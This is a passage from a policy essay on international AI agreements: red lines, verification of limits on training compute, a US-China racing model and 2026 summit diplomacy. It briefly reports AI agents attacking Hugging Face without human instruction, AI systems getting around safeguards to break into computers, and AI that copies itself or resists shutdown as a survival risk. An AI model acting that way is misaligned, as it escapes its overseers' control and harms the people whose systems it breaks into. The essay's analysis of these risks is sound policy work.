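But a leader can make the final decision and still depend on AI for everything that leads up to it, including assessing threats and consulting advisers. If an AI system reports an attack and the president has ten minutes to respond, human control may mean little more than approving the system's advice. Lin (2025) therefore calls for "meaningful" human control and for governments to consider AI's effect on their whole nuclear posture. He adds that agreements on military AI are hard to verify, so states should also limit themselves. AI could also help, for example by giving people better information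 for catching mistakes.

AI outside the chain of command can be just as dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that a system able to reliably find submerged missile submarines could weaken nuclear deterrence, even if humans controlled every launch.

Conventional weapons are more contentious. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and a Chinese deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, has also said that the world must prevent such weapons, according to Fast Company (2025). The international ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently is a partial precedent. Scher and colleagues point out that it forbids states to use or transfer such weapons, but not to develop or test them. That can be enough for a weapon that does nothing until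 a soldier fires it, but it may not be enough for a superintelligence, which might act before anyone decides to use it.

### Which uses threaten survival

Most of the proposed red lines concern harms that humanity would survive. The table sorts the main examples by their worst plausible result.

| Use or behaviour | Does it bear on survival? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that copies or improves itself without permission, or that nobody can switch off | Yes | People could lose control permanently |
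| AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Yes, in the worst case | Billions could die, though probably not everyone |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes, in the worst case | An engineered disease could spread worldwide |
| Mass surveillance | Yes, if it makes a dictatorship permanent | People could lose the ability to decide their own future |
| Attacks on power and water supplies | Probably not | Many could die, but others could rebuild |
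| Autonomous weapons | Probably not | They kill people within wars that humanity can survive |
| Mass manipulation | Probably not | It could do lasting damage to politics |
| Impersonation and harm to children | No | The victims suffer, but humanity is not in danger |

Some cases could move between the groups. An army of autonomous weapons could help a dictator stay in power, because it would not need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If a ruler also used AI for surveillance and propaganda, the combination could threaten humanity's future even if no single use did.

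The campaign says that the same six subjects came up at each of its workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. A treaty on all six would attract more supporters than one on loss of control alone, but a dispute about autonomous weapons could delay the parts on which survival depends. Separate agreements would prevent a dispute about one subject from delaying the others.

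### Rules on development, capability and use

Each kind of rule fails in a different way if states adopt it alone.

| What the rule limits | The danger it stops best | What it misses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Development: the size of training runs and some research | Somebody building superintelligence before it is safe | Misuse of existing models, and small secret projects once methods improve |
| Capability: what a model may be able to do before its developer must stop, secure it or keep it closed | A declared model that becomes dangerous sooner than expected | Models that nobody submits for testing, abilities that tests fail to find, and accidents during tests |
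| Use: what people may do with AI | Dangerous choices by governments and companies that obey the rules | Criminals, and AI systems that act against their instructions |

The attack on Hugging Face shows a weakness of rules on use. No human told OpenAI's agents to carry it out, so it could have happened without anyone breaking a ban on using AI for cyberattacks. A limit on capability could have required OpenAI to isolate the agents better before testing them. A limit on development could have prevented the attack only if it had been strict enough to stop OpenAI from training those agents.

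Biological weapons call for a different mix of controls. A ban on larger training runs would not stop a criminal who already had a capable open-weight model, and a ban on misuse would not deter somebody willing to kill millions. Testing models before their developers publish the weights could keep the most useful help away from attackers, as long as every developer did it. After a dangerous release, people would have to rely on vaccines, masks and clean air.

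If the main threat to survival is loss of control over superintelligence, a limit on development is the only rule that takes effect before the dangerous system exists. It is also the most burdensome rule and has the greatest effect on science. Keeping nuclear weapons under human control imposes very little burden by comparison, and states can agree to it without first agreeing on whether superintelligence is near.

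## Checking that states comply

A government that accepts limits on AI will want to know whether its rivals are obeying them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, thinks the United States could never know this about China. He said on Fox News in September 2026 that the Cold War was different, and that in this case "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He was playing on "trust, but verify", a Russian proverb that President Reagan liked to quote in arms talks with the Soviet Union.

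If Sacks is right, a treaty would restrain only the states that chose to comply. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, agrees that trust is missing and that perfect verification is impossible. But Wagman, who spent years working against money laundering, thinks a treaty only has to make cheating so easy to detect, and its consequences so severe, that complying is the rational choice.

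How reliably inspectors must detect cheating depends on the stakes. Suppose a state would gain *G* by cheating undetected and lose *L* if caught, and inspectors would catch it with probability *p*. A state that cheats can expect to lose more than it gains as long as *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. The loss therefore has to be more than three times the gain if inspectors catch a quarter of violations, but only just over a third of the gain if they catch three-quarters.

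The formula is less reassuring for superintelligence. A state that expected superintelligence to let it dominate the world might accept almost any penalty, and if it succeeded, there might be nobody able to punish it. Inspectors would have to find the project early enough for other states to stop it.

### Correct and complete declarations

Nearly every plan starts with self-reporting: states and companies declare which large collections of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors then check that the declarations are correct, meaning that the chips did what their owners claim, and complete, meaning that no chips or projects are missing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt this approach from the IAEA's nuclear inspections. They identify four things that can go wrong:

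- The declared work is not the work that the chips really did.
- The declaration is honest, but the work breaks the rules and the inspectors fail to notice.
- A registered data centre does extra work that nobody declared.
- Somebody has a large collection of chips that is on no register.

A state that wants to cheat needs only one way to do it, and will choose the one that inspectors are least likely to detect. If they would catch 95% of violations at registered data centres but only 30% at hidden ones, the state will use a hidden one and have a 30% chance of being caught.

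Letting inspectors see everything would make the declarations much easier to check, but it would expose a company's code and model weights, which are its most valuable secrets, and any military projects a government might be running on the same chips. Each method therefore has to show whether the owner complied while revealing as little else as possible.

The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for three months perform nearly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times the limit in MIRI's draft. So these methods could all work as intended and still miss runs that the draft would ban.

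### Three ways to watch the chips

Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers, three that observe the hardware and three that depend on people. Each layer could in principle cover all four kinds of violation.

The on-chip layer uses security features inside the AI chips. A chip with secure boot starts only if an agreed party has approved its system software. That software could record the chip's work and sign a certificate stating, for example, which code and data produced a particular model. This would expose false declarations and undeclared work. Chips could also be designed to run only with regularly renewed permission, which would make a hidden cluster useless. But whoever grants the permission could then switch off a rival's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

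A chip feature called Confidential Computing protects each side's secrets. Both sides supply encrypted data, and the chip will use it only in a program that both have approved. A developer could supply its model and an inspector could supply a test, and each would see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology.

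These features exist on many current chips, but they are probably not strong enough to resist a determined state. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

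Network taps avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices. They would sit on the cables between AI chips and record a random sample of the data passing through. Training a model produces different traffic from answering users' questions, so inspectors could check whether the sample matches the declared work. To protect the owner's secrets, both sides would examine the taps' design, take apart some taps chosen at random, and keep the taps off the internet.

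The strongest taps would have to cover the very fast links inside servers, which engineers would need to redesign. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are fairly hopeful about a related device, a secure processor that sits beside each chip and can check the chip's memory against the declaration. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

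Inspectors could also tap only the connection between a whole cluster and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this without a processor that both sides have to trust. The method produces raw evidence of what the cluster did, but inspectors would need other tools to interpret it.

Inspectors would rerun random pieces of a declared training run on computers they trust, to see whether they get roughly the same results. They would then estimate how much work the data centre did in total, using analog sensors that measure things such as the chips' power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Finally, they would check that the declared work accounts for nearly all of that total.

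Accounting for nearly all computing can still leave room for a large undeclared run. If 10,000 H100s run at half speed for 100 days, they perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the estimate of that total could be off by 10%, the owner could hide a run of 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times MIRI's limit. Baker and colleagues accept that this layer suits rules under which a small fraction of undeclared computing is not a serious concern.

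The reruns need a small cluster that both sides consider safe. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, and the inspected side would guard the building and check everything that left it. Nobody has built such a cluster for a treaty yet, and the tests that would detect a faked training record are also unfinished.

A company could instead prove mathematically what its chips computed. A zero-knowledge proof would do this without revealing anything else, and nobody would have to trust the hardware. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the main obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs require, and methods that require less, such as replaying parts of a training run, give only statistical assurance.

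### Three ways to learn from people

A large AI project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. None of these lists includes everybody who built and maintained the data centres.

Whistleblower programmes would encourage employees to report violations. Employees could see parts of their employer's declaration in confidence, meet inspectors regularly in person, and be paid for accurate reports. They could reveal any kind of violation, including one that no sensor would detect. The programmes need no new technology, and they protect secrets by limiting reports to a narrow list of subjects.

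The US Congress is considering a similar programme for chip smuggling. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that resulted from their information and forbid employers to punish them. A scientist in a secret state laboratory would need far more protection, perhaps including a way to leave the country.

If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do, the chance that at least one person reports it is 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. AI could make whistleblowing a much weaker check on states if it let a few loyal engineers do the work of hundreds, though some people would still have to run the project and look after the buildings.

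Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody wants to report it. Inspectors would question employees separately, and people who had agreed to lie might contradict one another. States could start interviews immediately, and could agree on the questions beforehand to keep inspectors away from unrelated secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

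National intelligence is the only layer that may work without the other side's permission. Spies, intercepted messages and hacking could reveal hidden chips or show that a declaration is false. The United States and China both have large intelligence services and are surely using this layer already. It does nothing to protect the other side's secrets. A government may also be unwilling to share its evidence with other countries because that could expose the source.

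Smaller countries in an agreement might have to rely on the superpowers to watch each other. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. Relying on the superpowers works as long as each wants to expose the other, but it gives smaller countries little protection if the two cheat together.

### Tracking chips

Inspectors could start with much simpler checks: visiting a data centre, counting the chips, and installing cameras to make sure nobody removes any. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. The strictest version, which would add short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

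Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. States could keep a register of each chip's location and check a random sample.

A chip could also help prove where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the device must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, so the method fails if somebody copies the key to another device. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem.

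American export controls may soon test chip tracking on a large scale. Congressional leaders have agreed to include the Chip Security Act in this year's defence bill, which has yet to pass. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that companies export. Nvidia and others in an industry group had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits.

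The Chip Security Act may allow fairly weak checks. A House committee passed it 42 to 0 in March, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. The blogger Laiba Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that it listed "periodic" audits as one option. An owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive, so random or short-notice visits would be much better.

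Video could make frequent visits cheaper. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes walkthroughs in which an auditor watches remotely and directs the staff through the building. It presents export controls as a chance to test methods that a later AI treaty could use.

The record of export controls so far is some of the best evidence for Sacks's view. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The plausible range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, partly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%.

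A treaty with China would be easier to enforce than American export controls on chips have been. American officials could not freely inspect data centres in China, where selling smuggled chips was legal. Under a treaty, China would have to declare its chips and admit inspectors, and any undeclared chip would be evidence of cheating. These rules would help less if the Chinese government itself were hiding the chips.

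### How large a secret project could be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape notice by outsiders. Satellites can usually find one with 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant that looks out of place on a small building. A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones.

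The table adds how much training each site could do in a year at half speed.

| H100s at the site | What outsiders might notice | Training in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Power use and cooling that are difficult to conceal | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10,000 | A large cooling plant on a small building | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or supermarket's | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
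| 100 | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Even the smallest site could break MIRI's ban within eight months. Satellite monitoring might therefore be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it cannot enforce one of 10²⁴.

These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state did try, outsiders could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Their 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

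Sales records give a very rough upper limit on how many advanced AI chips could be hidden. Of the 20.2 million in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. Most of those probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has identified, and they are unlikely to be in one place.

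Finding old chips is hardest at the start of an agreement. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onward, the hidden stock could not grow. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking feasible today because so few companies make advanced chips. An agreement in 2027 would leave fewer chips to find than one in 2032, which would follow five more years of untracked production.

Known data centres are much easier to control than small hidden ones. If inspectors cannot work out what a site is doing, its owner can switch it off, and the inspectors can confirm that it stays off. This would be expensive, but it needs no trust and no new technology. Sacks's claim that "we can't verify" is therefore too strong for declared data centres, though it is much closer to the truth for small hidden ones.

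### What six imperfect checks add up to

Several weak checks can together catch most violations. If six independent checks each catch a violation 40% of the time, the chance that all six miss it is 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

In practice, several checks can fail for the same reason. A small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and informants at once, and one hardware flaw could undermine several technical methods. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that depend on people, the six would be equivalent to only two independent checks, which would catch 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of violations.

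Less extreme links also matter. Let *c* be the share of violations that escape every check because of a shared weakness. If each check still catches 40% of all violations, it must catch 0.4/(1 − *c*) of the others. The chance that at least one check succeeds is then

(1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − 0.4/(1 − *c*))⁶].

| Violations that escape every check for a shared reason | Violations that the six checks catch together |
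|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% |

Adding a seventh check of the same kind would barely help in the lower rows. A check that fails for different reasons, such as a financial audit, would be better. Baker and colleagues point out that the layers can also support one another. For example, someone who wants to tamper with chips or sensors needs technicians, and any of them might talk.

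Checks also need to catch violations quickly, because a large training run can finish within 100 days, after which the developer can copy the weights and hide them. If checks catch 95% of violations within a year, and the chance of catching an undetected violation is the same each day, they catch only about 57% within 100 days.

Checks can also raise false alarms, and the number of these grows with the number of sites checked. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Suppose six independent checks each have a 1% chance per year of leading to a false accusation against an honest site. The owners of about 59 out of 1,000 honest sites would then be falsely accused each year, or about 1,170 out of 20,000.

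Inspectors could act only when two checks both raise an alarm. That would reduce false accusations to about 1.5 a year at 1,000 sites, or 29 at 20,000. But inspectors would catch only 77% of violations, even if the checks were fully independent. A sensible compromise would be to treat one alarm as a reason to ask questions and two as a reason for an urgent visit.

Rivals may also disagree about what an alarm means. If false alarms send inspectors to 59 Chinese data centres in a year and they find no violations, China may suspect them of spying. The false alarm rate could matter as much to an agreement's survival as the detection rate.

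### What inspectors can check now and later

Scher and Thiergart write that most of the technical methods they studied need years of research. They are still optimistic about verification because physical access can often replace technology. For example, an inspector who can enter a data centre, examine the code and talk to the staff does not have to rely on a perfectly secure chip.

Another recommendation is to connect groups of chips with slow cables, which would prevent large training runs but still let the chips run existing models. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry answers to users, since a thousand words take up only a few kilobytes, but it would be too slow for training updates, which are around 200 gigabytes each for a model with 100 billion weights. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing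 any code, although training methods that need less communication would require a lower speed limit.

The following table estimates when inspectors could check the main claims that a state might make. It assumes that the state lets them in.

| Claim | When inspectors could check it |
|---|---|
| The declared chips are where the owner says | Now, by counting them and installing cameras |
| A closed data centre is switched off | Now |
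| New advanced chips go only to registered sites | Soon, if the few manufacturers cooperate |
| A working data centre did only what it declared | Partly now with access to code; after years of development if the code must stay secret |
| The model that passed a safety test is the one in use | Simple versions soon; secure ones after years of development |
| Nobody has a hidden site with 100,000 H100s | Mostly now, though not with certainty |
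| Nobody has a hidden site with 100 H100s | Perhaps never by searching; only by tracking chips |
| Nobody is doing forbidden research on a small scale | Probably never |

A researcher can test an idea for a better algorithm in minutes on one computer, or work on it with no computer at all. Informants might reveal an organised programme, but no inspector can rule out that a few people are thinking about such ideas. Copies of model weights are nearly as hard to find, because they fit on a storage device small enough to keep in a drawer.

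Scher and Thiergart warn that even if inspectors could prove they had tested the right model, the tests might not reveal everything that matters about it.

An agreement is therefore easiest to verify while dangerous AI still needs a large data centre. Better algorithms will move more violations towards the bottom of the table. Baker and colleagues conclude that nobody can expect to indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of computation or capability, and that the main thing verification can do is give people time to prepare defences.

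### How long nuclear verification took

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, and governments founded the IAEA twelve years later. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, relying mainly on satellites to check compliance. They did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until the treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, 42 years after the first test.

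Checking that declarations were complete took even longer. For decades, IAEA inspectors concentrated on nuclear material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while under inspection. In 1997, the IAEA adopted a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activities, but it applies only to states that accept it.

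This history weakens Sacks's contrast with the Soviet Union. The superpowers began limiting their missiles when they trusted each other very little and could not inspect each other's bases. They chose limits that satellites could check, such as the number of missile silos, and added more intrusive inspections later. A first AI agreement could similarly cover only very large data centres and leave smaller ones until there are better ways to check them.

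Research on verifying AI agreements has barely started. Baker and colleagues found only a handful of papers on the subject from 2023 to 2025. In 2024, funders gave $4.1 million for work on secure processors that could monitor AI chips, about the price of 130 H100 chips. More money could speed up the research, and AI might help engineers find flaws in the designs.

But AI verifiers may not have time to correct a mistake like the IAEA's. Iraq's secret programme had not produced a bomb when inspectors found it, and a single bomb would not have ended humanity. A secret project to build superintelligence might be discovered only after it had succeeded, so verifiers would have to look for undeclared chips from the first day of any agreement meant to prevent such a project.

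## Why the leading states have not agreed

The United States and China both have reasons to keep racing to develop AI, even if both fear the outcome. Technology is not the only obstacle to an agreement, since inspectors could already check compliance with a limit on the largest data centres.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race is worth +10 to a state and losing it is worth −10. If both hold back, each gets 0. If anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, which is worth −100 to both, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The average results for one state are:

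| This state's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 − 90*p* |
| Race | 10 − 110*p* | −100*p* |

If the other state holds back, racing is better only when 10 − 110*p* is more than zero, so *p* must be below 1/11, or about 9%. If the other state races, racing is better by 10(1 − *p*), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. In this example, a state that holds back alone still faces the danger, and it loses the race if everyone survives.

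When the risk is below 9%, both states race, although both would do better if they held back together. When it is above 9%, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Convincing both governments that AI is very dangerous would therefore make mutual restraint stable, but to start holding back, each would also need assurance that the other would do the same.

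The assurance a state needs depends on the risk. If *r* is the chance that the other state will hold back, then holding back is the better choice when

*r* > (1 − *p*)/(10*p*).

| Risk of catastrophe if anyone races | Value of racing while the other holds back | How sure a state must be that the other will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +8.9 | No assurance is enough |
| 5% | +4.5 | No assurance is enough |
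| 10% | −1 | 90% |
| 20% | −12 | 40% |
| 50% | −45 | 10% |

The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If American leaders put it at 5% and Chinese leaders at 20%, the Americans will race regardless of what China does. Chinese leaders who expect this will race too, so the less worried government in effect decides for both.

### What the example leaves out

The −100 for a catastrophe is arbitrary, and many people would say extinction is far more than ten times as bad as losing a race. If it were −1,000, racing against a state that holds back would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 1%.

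The example also treats the two states as equals. If one of them has an 80% chance of winning when both race, the race is worth +6 to it before counting the danger, so it prefers the race to mutual restraint whenever the risk is below about 5.7%. The weaker state always prefers mutual restraint. This may be one reason Chinese leaders speak more warmly of international control than American leaders do, although China would also have to give up its hope of overtaking the United States.

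A second state joining the race probably makes a catastrophe more likely, because the leader has less time for safety. If the risk is 10% with one state racing and more than 19% with two, a state is better off staying out even when its rival is racing. A government that believed this would have a good reason to slow down alone.

Real governments also make this choice repeatedly. If each can quickly see what the other is doing, it can hold back for a month and keep holding back only if the other does the same. An agreement can add penalties for racing, which help even when the risk is low. But the example also leaves out companies and all other states, each of which has to hold back too.

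### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, two days before Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit, 22 political leaders published a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the original signatories, who came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan. They ask for three things:

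- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, which include mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

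An institution with all these powers would rank well above a hotline on the scale of regimes. But the leaders ask states only to explore the idea, and meeting to discuss it would not halt training. The original signatories did not include the United States, China, France, Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. Among the signatories, the Netherlands may have the most direct influence over the supply of chips, because ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is Dutch.

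### The Washington summit

The United States and China had started their own talks a few days earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for about eight hours and discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). China's commerce ministry said this round of trade talks included the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

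Trump and Xi then made the arrangement official. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists two steps as its seventh result: a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints almost word for word, describes the same two steps. According to the fact sheet, both leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. The Chinese list does not mention this and keeps the term "AI".

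Neither government promised to limit anything. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

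Xi spoke more about responsibility. At the White House he said that both countries had a duty to keep AI under human control, and he described healthy economic competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up, without winners and losers, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. When a journalist asked days later whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

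### The Shenzhen meeting and the G20

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. Three days later, it was still unclear whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate more closely on AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

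Trump told the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that he then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to control or stifle the technology. He may have been objecting only to a world regulator, not to every deal with China, but a binding limit on development would be hard to reconcile with what he said.

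The most concrete result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him saying, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That wording would still allow an AI system to order a small attack, and small attacks can start wars. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither version appeared in any written statement after the talks.

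The two presidents did agree to a written text that day, together with Vladimir Putin. None of the four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) mentions AI. The three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They also called state consent a principle of paramount importance. They aimed this point at the International Criminal Court, but governments that hold this view are unlikely to give AI inspectors power over a state that objects.

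China and the United States have scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. The next summit is the G20 in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The main subjects are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*. South Africa, which signed the Call for Control, is not invited. A summit with deregulation as a main subject is an unlikely place to create a new regulator, though Trump and Xi could still reach an AI agreement in a private meeting.

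A year of unusually friendly summits has produced only a dialogue and a plan for a hotline, so it is hard to be confident that an effective regime is coming. People who put the overall risk at 10% would need that confidence to accept the claim that humanity cannot survive without international control.

### Different views of the risk

Trump and the leaders who signed the Call for Control were responding to the same summer's incidents. Trump has called the broader alarm about AI a "hoax", according to The Tribune, while the signatories cited AI systems that had got around safeguards and broken into real computers. In the example, a government that puts the risk at 0.12%, the median sceptic's estimate, will race, while one that puts it at 20%, the median concerned participant's estimate, would hold back if it had enough assurance. More evidence about the risk could therefore help to secure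 an agreement more than better diplomacy would, if it raised the less worried side's estimate past the threshold for holding back.

Public statements are only a rough guide to what leaders believe. A president who privately feared AI might call the fear a hoax to avoid looking weak or frightening investors, while one who was not very worried might speak of human control because it sounds responsible and commits them to nothing. The Tribune says that China seems happy to take the moral high ground in its language "while conceding nothing on capability". Neither government has offered to stop a particular training run.

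### Fear of losing the lead

Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. On this view, an agreement that gave up the lead would make Americans less safe. The argument is reasonable for hackers, whom better defensive tools can stop, but much weaker for loss of control, because the most advanced developer is likely to face that danger first.

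The United States has kept tightening its chip controls while it talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips rented in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

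Chip controls might give the United States something to trade in a negotiation. China could accept inspections and limits on training in return for better access to chips. But tightening the controls also gives China more reason to build its own chips, and once it has enough, the offer is worth less. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is developing its own supply, although he thinks it is "probably many years behind".

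### Mistrust

Each side is suspicious of the other's reasons for wanting to talk. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had called for AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, and the commentators expected further American controls whatever happened. Many Americans, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, distrust China.

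A government that thinks this way will suspect a trick in almost any proposal. If the United States suggests a limit on open-weight models, China may see an attempt to protect American companies that charge for theirs. If China suggests a cap on computing power, Americans may suspect that it wants to cancel their advantage in chips. Both suspicions could be partly right, because each country would naturally propose limits that hurt its rival more than itself.

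The remedy in the two-state example is to raise *r*, the chance that the other side will hold back. Promises do little to raise it, and small measures that both sides can check would do more. For example, each government could let the other's experts watch it test a model that is already public. This would reveal no important secret, and it would show whether officials on both sides can carry out what their presidents announce.

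### Trade and commercial stakes

The US-China AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, and economic officials lead it. The Washington summit also produced Chinese purchases of American coal, two pandas for the Atlanta zoo and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Discussing AI alongside trade has some advantages, because the officials meet often and either country can offer concessions on one subject in return for another. But a dispute about soya beans or rare earths could stop the talks on AI safety.

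Companies in the two countries would also be hurt by different rules. American companies lead in the largest and most expensive models, so a cap on training would hurt them most. Chinese companies compete by giving away good models or selling them cheaply, and Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Limits on publishing weights would damage that strategy. A fair agreement might have to include both limits, so that each government could show its companies that their rivals were also giving something up.

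### Approval at home

Two-thirds of the Senate must approve any treaty an American president signs, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. A president can make a less formal agreement without this vote, but a later president can abandon it just as easily. Trump has about two years left in office, which is a short time to negotiate, approve and begin a system of inspections.

Congress can also make diplomacy harder without voting on a treaty. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that its members can use hearings, investigations and oversight to complicate a president's policy, though she expects the White House to remain influential. Trump may face more of this resistance because his party did badly in the November elections. Congress could also push for stronger AI rules than he wants.

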